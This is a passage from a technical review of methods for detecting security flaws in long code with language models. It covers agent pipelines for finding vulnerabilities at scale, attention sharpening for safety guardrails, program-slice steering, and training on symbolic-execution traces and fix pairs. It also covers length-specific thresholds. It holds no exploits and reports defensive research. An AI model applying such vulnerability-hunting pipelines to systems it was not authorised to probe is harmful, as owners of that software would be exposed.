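The false positives show the any-piece problem on a larger scale. Antaeus wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the functions it analysed, including at least one in every repository, so a yes/no verdict on each repository would always have been "vulnerable". Some of these false positives may be real flaws that nobody has recorded. Antaeus's last step reduced their number from 2,309 to 1,732. It compares similar operations and drops a concern if the model raised it about most of them, since a whole project is more likely to follow a convention than to repeat the same mistake everywhere. The step thus uses the correlation between errors to remove them. It discarded no real detections, but it would discard a real flaw that developers had copied throughout a project.

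### How the strongest systems divide a codebase

Cloudflare searched more than fifty of its own repositories for security flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding them (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It first pointed a single coding agent at a repository. Cloudflare estimates that one session on 100,000 lines of code usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might try before the context window fills up. The software then condenses earlier material, which can erase findings.

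Cloudflare therefore has one agent map the repository and write a list of tasks, each pairing one kind of attack with one part of the code. About fifty agents work on these tasks at a time, and they can compile and run test attacks. A separate agent then tries to disprove each finding, but can't report any of its own. Further steps revisit thinly covered areas, merge findings with the same cause, and check whether an attacker could reach each flaw from outside.

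Anthropic's researchers divided projects by file. They had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then gave each agent a different file to focus on, starting with the highest-rated. A final agent reviewed the reports. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a product that first writes a threat model, a summary of what a system does and where it is exposed, and uses it to guide the search for flaws. The product then tries to reproduce each suspected flaw in a clean container. OpenAI warns that the first scan of a large repository can take several days.

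Dividing the work is evidently still necessary, even with large context windows. But Cloudflare's tenth of a percent estimates how much a session can investigate before its context window fills up, not the error rate on code already in the window. These agents also get specific instructions, many attempts, the means to run code, and a second opinion. Neither their success nor the decision to divide the work shows whether a model would label a long file correctly in one pass.

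The totals also don't measure how many flaws the systems miss. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Armillotta and colleagues cite figures showing that Project Glasswing had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities by May 22, 2026. Maintainers had received reports of 1,596 and had patched 97. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes 27 findings. The severity rating was wrong for 14 of them, and too high for 13 of those 14. Severity depends on how people deploy a program and what access an attacker already has, and this information is seldom in the source code.

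## Changing the model, its training or its threshold

A developer can keep the input whole and change the classifier instead. This avoids the risk of deleting the evidence by slicing or separating it from its context by splitting.

### Sharper attention in selected heads

When Chen and colleagues multiplied their guardrails' attention to the unsafe passage, they had to know where the passage was. A practical version of the method can't rely on that. It divides every attention score in the selected heads by a temperature *τ* below 1 before applying softmax:

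*α*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ/*τ*) / (e^(*s*₁/*τ*) + … + e^(*s*ₙ/*τ*)).

Setting *τ* to 0.5 doubles every gap between two scores. If a decisive token led all others by 6, it now leads by 12, and its weight rises from 0.07 to 0.97 in an input of 5,000 tokens and from 0.008 to 0.76 in one of 50,000.

Sharpening gives more weight to whichever token already scores highest. If a harmless token scores 1 point higher than the decisive one, it gets 2.7 times as much weight before sharpening and 7.4 times as much afterwards. The researchers therefore used inputs with planted passages to find heads that reliably attended more to harmful passages than to filler, and sharpened only those heads. A code classifier would need heads that reliably attend more to a flawed line than to similar lines around it, which is a harder requirement.

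The table gives the average F1 of the six guardrails when they read the text normally, when the top 10% of these heads are sharpened at *τ* = 0.5, and when the text is split into 128-word pieces.

| Words | Normal reading | Sharpened heads | 128-word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| 1,024 | 73.8 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| 4,096 | 59.8 | 74.2 | 79.8 |
| 16,384 | 49.2 | 65.4 | 78.4 |
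| 32,768 | 40.2 | 56.2 | 77.4 |

Sharpening helps at every length, but F1 still falls by 27 points from the shortest inputs to the longest. Sharpening further can lower F1. With the same heads at *τ* = 0.1, F1 at 256 words was 79.0, lower than with normal reading.

The full system chooses its number of heads and temperature the same way the splitting system chooses its piece size. Across five test sets, it gained 12.6 points on average, compared with 21.8 for splitting. More frequent flagging explains some of the gain on the main test set, where the false positive rate rose from 16.9% to 21.9%. But on two sets of lengthened chatbot replies, F1 rose by 15 to 20 points while the false positive rate fell, so the guardrails became better at telling safe from unsafe text. Two Nemotron guardrails improved by 27 and 28 points, while PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard improved by less than 2. One of the Nemotron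 models had given unreadable answers to 36% of the longest inputs, so part of its gain may come from answers that became readable.

On prose passages surrounded by source code as filler, F1 rose from 67.9 to 76.5. The system reads a text again if the first verdict is "safe", so it processes 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single reading would. It also needs access to the model's internal computations, so it cannot work with models that developers can use only through a provider's interface.

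### Steering attention toward a slice

Rong and colleagues use program analysis to decide which tokens deserve more attention. Their method, CodeSteer, finds the statements that depend on the program's input and also affect its output, and adds the conditions that control them. Each token *k* in the prompt receives a relevance *p*ₖ, which is highest for tokens in these statements. CodeSteer then changes the attention weights to

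*α*′ₖ = *α*ₖ(*p*ₖ + *ε*)^*β* / Σⱼ *α*ⱼ(*p*ⱼ + *ε*)^*β*,

where *β* sets the strength of the steering and the small constant *ε* keeps the other tokens from dropping to zero. Unlike an ordinary slicer, CodeSteer deletes nothing, so a mistake in the slice need not remove the evidence.

The researchers steer about a quarter of the attention heads in some of the later layers, and only while the model generates its answer. By then the model has already processed the program with its normal attention, so steering can't undo errors from that stage. If a classifier answers with one word, steering would also apply to very few steps.

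Models became less accurate at predicting the output of short Java programs when the programs were obfuscated, which made them harder to read without changing their behaviour. CodeSteer recovered much of the lost accuracy, and usually helped more than naming the relevant code in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 76.5% to 64.0% under obfuscation, and rose to 73.0% with the prompt and 77.4% with CodeSteer's steering.

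How much steering helped depended on what made the code confusing. When the researchers added branches that never run, steering raised accuracy from 63.8% to 71.3%. When they reversed conditions and swapped the corresponding branches, steering made little difference (71.1% and 70.8%), because the model was already attending to the right line but still had to interpret it. Many flaws pose the same difficulty. Someone who reads the bounds check in `read_name` still has to decide whether it should compare with `msg_len` or `msg_len - 1`.

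The evidence on longer programs is limited. Of 820 programs with 300 to 600 lines, the analysis tool could slice only 152. On those, obfuscation lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 33.9%, and steering restored it to 35.8%. In another test, on one C program with a buffer overflow, the model detected the overflow even without steering. Steering corrected the model's description of the input length and led it to identify a second out-of-bounds write, the zero byte that ends the copied text. A vulnerability label has no output statement to trace back from, so a developer using CodeSteer for classification would have to choose a suspicious operation as the endpoint.

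### A separate route for related functions

A model can also take in surrounding code without adding it to the token sequence of the function it has to judge. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CTX-Coder*, built such a model from Llama 3.1 8B. It reads the target function as ordinary text, but receives the functions that call the target, or that the target calls, as vectors that Llama has computed beforehand, one per token. Eight added cross-attention layers let the target function's tokens take information from these vectors.

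Cross-attention has its own softmax, so related functions don't take attention weight from the target function's tokens in the ordinary layers. The related functions still share attention weight with one another in the added layers, and a long target function still dilutes attention to its own lines.

To teach the new layers to read the lists, the researchers first trained the model to reproduce a function from its list, then to reproduce a named function when given up to ten lists. This training used 371,682 functions from 146 projects. They then fine-tuned the model to detect six types of flaw and compared it with other fine-tuned models that received the same related functions as text. An answer counted as a true positive only if it included the right type. The table gives F1 by total lines of code.

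| Model | Under 150 lines | 150–299 lines | 300 lines or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTX-Coder (10 billion parameters) | 84.4 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.8 | 58.3 | 54.5 |
| SecGPT 14B | 75.4 | 53.5 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8 | 42.0 | 35.8 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 66.5 | 38.9 | 27.8 |

CTX-Coder's F1 fell by 5% from the shortest group to the middle one, while the F1 of the other language models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned fell by between 24% and 42%. The paper's abstract cites this comparison as evidence of robustness to long code, but the advantage mostly disappears above 300 lines. CTX-Coder leads Qwen 2.5 14B by 21.8 points in the middle group and by 5.0 in the longest. From the shortest group to the longest, the two models' F1 fell by almost the same proportion, 29.5% and 29.0%.

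It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the architecture. CTX-Coder had an overall F1 of 78.1 with the extra training but only 42.7 without it, well below plain Llama's 57.9. Plain Llama never received comparable extra training, so training on hundreds of thousands of functions may explain part of the difference. Adding cross-attention layers twice as often raised F1 to 80.9, which suggests that the layers matter, though it required more computation.

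The vulnerable functions came from old versions of projects and the safe ones from the latest versions, so a model could pick up on differences in age. The safe functions were not fixed versions of the vulnerable ones, so the test doesn't show whether CTX-Coder can tell vulnerable code from the same code after a fix.

### Training on records of bugs

Bayer and colleagues tried to improve the model's reasoning by training Qwen3-8B on the output of Soteria, a symbolic execution tool. Such a tool runs a program with unknowns in place of actual inputs, follows the possible paths, and records the conditions under which an error occurs. For `read_name`, it would leave the message unspecified and find that the copy runs past the end of the message whenever `name_len` exceeds `msg_len - 1`.

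The researchers ran Soteria on about a million C files from public repositories and obtained 34,495 usable records, or traces. They kept the 3,208 in which Soteria had proved that the error occurs on every possible input. Training on these took about ten minutes on eight graphics processors. The table shows percentage accuracy on the balanced set of C programs, counting unfinished answers as wrong.

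| Training | Extended reasoning | Faulty programs caught | Correct programs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 49.4 | 90.7 |
| None | Yes | 48.0 | 85.4 |
| 3,208 bug traces | No | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| 3,208 bug traces | Yes | 67.3 | 78.0 |
| The same C files without traces | No | 40.2 | 87.4 |
| All 34,495 traces | No | 39.9 | 83.8 |

Without extended reasoning, training on bug traces mainly made the model report more faults. It caught 7 percentage points more of the faulty programs but also wrongly flagged 11 percentage points more of the correct ones. With extended reasoning, the training raised recall much more, and most of the drop in accuracy on correct programs came from unfinished answers. Training on the C files alone lowered recall, so the improvement must have come from something in the traces that extra code did not provide.

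The improvement extended to problems that Soteria doesn't check for. Compared with the original model without reasoning, recall rose from 78.5% to 94.5% on programs that might never finish and from 57.5% to 69.0% on data races, although the second gain was not statistically significant. On memory errors it rose from 19.0% to 47.0%, so more than half still went undetected.

The trained model did better than the original at every program length, but its recall still declined as programs grew, possibly because the training texts were short, averaging about 1,400 tokens. The selection also left out bugs that depend on a particular input, such as the one in `read_name`, although overlooking the triggering case was the models' most common mistake. Training on a larger set with many such bugs gave a recall of only 50.2% without reasoning, but that set also contained far fewer bugs that always occur,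 so the comparison doesn't show that input-dependent bugs are bad training data.

Using a larger model worked better than training the small one. Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning reached 86.5% overall accuracy without any traces, compared with 72.7% for the trained 8B model. The larger model costs more to run on every program, whereas the trace training is a one-time expense.

### Training on fix pairs

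Training can also target the length shortcut, a classifier's tendency to score longer code as more dangerous. Bian and colleagues developed CFVul for this. It first divides a function into overlapping windows of up to 128 tokens and combines them into one list of numbers, *z*, which covers the whole function, including any fix beyond CodeBERT's usual cut-off. The classification head then computes a raw score, *f*(*z*, *L*), from *z* and a separate input, the logarithm of the function's length, *L*.

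For each fix pair, training adds a penalty that compares the two versions at the same length input, the average *L̄* of their two log lengths:

ln(1 + e^(−[*f*(*z*⁺, *L̄*) − *f*(*z*⁻, *L̄*)])).

Here *z*⁺ represents the vulnerable version and *z*⁻ the fixed one. The penalty is small only when the vulnerable version scores well above the fixed version.

When CFVul classifies a new function, it ignores the real length. It computes the probability at 32 reference lengths, drawn once from the training data, and averages them:

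*s*(*x*) = (1/32) Σᵣ σ(*f*(*z*(*x*), *l*ᵣ)).

Suppose there are three reference lengths instead of 32. From shortest to longest, a vulnerable function gets probabilities of being vulnerable of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.46, and its repaired version gets 0.15, 0.25 and 0.41. If the vulnerable version's real length is the middle one and the repaired version's is the longest, using real lengths gives 0.30 and 0.41, which wrongly ranks the repaired version as more likely to be vulnerable. Averaging over all three lengths gives 0.32 and 0.27, which ranks them correctly.

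CodeBERT ranked 59.4% of PrimeVul fix pairs correctly, up from 41.9%. For fixes that lengthened the function by more than 15%, the share rose from 25.8% to 48.4%, still no better than guessing. The next table shows which parts of the method matter. The third column is the rank correlation between score and length among safe functions, and the fourth is AUROC when comparing functions of nearly equal length.

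| Version | Fix pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with length | AUROC at similar length | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 41.9% | 0.85 | 0.670 | 29.6% |
| CFVul | 59.4% | 0.67 | 0.675 | 20.9% |
| CFVul, real length instead of reference lengths | 39.4% | 0.88 | 0.674 | 26.5% |
| CFVul without the pair penalty | 39.0% | 0.70 | 0.667 | 28.5% |
| Windows and pair penalty, no length input | 58.1% | 0.83 | 0.632 | 27.5% |

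The pair penalty accounts for most of the improvement on fix pairs. A model with the penalty but no separate length input came within 1.3 points of the full method. Using each version's own length in the penalty made almost no difference (59.0%). The length input and the averaging matter more for single functions, where they weaken the link between length and score.

CFVul does not remove that link, since *z* still carries information about length and the correlation remains high, at 0.67. When the researchers padded vulnerable functions with real comments, CFVul scored the longer copy higher in 74% of pairs, compared with 98% for CodeBERT. At equal length, the two models ranked the flawed version above its repair about equally often (80% and 83%), so with this padding CFVul's gain came from reacting less to length. With padding made of hyphens, CFVul also did much better at equal length,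 ranking the flawed version higher 71% of the time, compared with 28% for CodeBERT.

The method lowers some conventional accuracy scores. Recall on PrimeVul fell by almost 9 points and F1 fell from 0.225 to 0.193. On MegaVul, F1 fell from 0.293 to 0.175, although it rose slightly on two other collections. Some loss is unavoidable if long functions are more often vulnerable and the classifier stops using that fact. Increasing the weight of the pair penalty raised the share of correct rankings to 64.3% but lowered AUROC among functions of similar length to 0.600.

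Because most repairs add code, a classifier could also satisfy the penalty through the opposite shortcut, treating added code as a sign of safety. On BigVul, CodeBERT already tended to lower its score more when a repair added more code (a rank correlation of −0.40), and CFVul strengthened this correlation to −0.55. Testing CFVul on changes that look like repairs but leave the flaw in place would show whether this is a problem, but Bian and colleagues note that they did not run such a test.

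### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues prompt the model to shorten its own input. They first ask it to copy out everything relevant to the question, then ask the question in a new conversation that contains only the copied material.

This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7% with 26,250 tokens of essays added. Accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% without the essays, so some of the gain is unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained at most about 4 points on two question-answering tasks, and nothing on one of them at 128,000 tokens.

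The method takes an extra call to the model and fails if the copy is incomplete. Du and colleagues left the open models out of the question-answering test because their retrieval errors made results worse than answering directly. They did not test code classification, where the model would have to select the relevant lines before it had analysed the program. If it copied the repaired `read_name` but left out the two checks, the second conversation would contain the flawed version. The model can also hide a flaw by leaving out the statement that causes it.

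Adding worked examples to the prompt does not replace training on them. When Bayer and colleagues put two Soteria traces in Qwen3-8B's prompt, one with a bug and one without, recall fell from 49.4% to 41.1%. The traces also made the prompt longer, so either their content or their length could have caused the drop.

### A different threshold for each length

The easiest change is to adjust the classifier's alarm threshold for long code, which leaves the model and the prompt as they are. If scores drift toward "safe" as code gets longer, a developer can lower the threshold, and if they drift toward "vulnerable", raise it. This corrects a shift that affects flawed and safe code equally, but it can't restore the gap between their scores if that gap has narrowed.

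The error rates of Bayer and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy a better threshold could recover, assuming again that margins follow normal distributions with a variance of 1. On programs of more than 100 lines, Mistral Large 3's implied mean margins are −1.15 for faulty programs and −2.17 for correct ones. Moving the threshold from 0 to −1.66, halfway between them, would raise recall from 12.5% to about 70%, the false positive rate from 1.5% to about 30%, and accuracy from 55.5% to about 70%. GPT-OSS 20B is already 70% accurate on these programs, and a better threshold would add almost nothing. Even with the best threshold for each length, Mistral Large 3's accuracy would drop from about 87% on shorter programs to 70% on longer ones.

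In that test, Mistral Large 3 gave written verdicts, which have no threshold to adjust. To set one, a developer would need the model's scores for the two possible answers, or would have to ask the model several times and flag the code when, say, two out of ten answers report a fault.

Bian and colleagues tested length-specific thresholds on code as part of CFVul. They divided functions into five length groups and set each group's threshold so that 1% of its safe validation functions would trigger an alarm. Replacing a single threshold with these separate ones reduced the longest group's share of test-set alarms from 76% to 24%. Each group had roughly 5,000 validation functions, so only about 50 safe ones lay above each threshold, and a smaller validation set would give less reliable thresholds.

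Spreading alarms more evenly across function lengths is not necessarily better. Flaws are much more common in PrimeVul's long functions, so an alarm on a long function is more likely to be correct, even if recall and the false positive rate are the same at every length. If a classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, a single threshold would find the most flaws for a given number of alarms. Separate thresholds for different lengths make sense when length distorts the scores or when reviewers don't want to neglect short functions.

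Thresholds also can't correct fix reversal within a length group, because no shared threshold can flag the flawed version and clear a repaired version that scores higher. A repair that lengthens a function from 290 to 310 tokens moves it into the next of the five groups, where a higher threshold may clear it. But adding 20 tokens of comments to the flawed version would move it into that group too.
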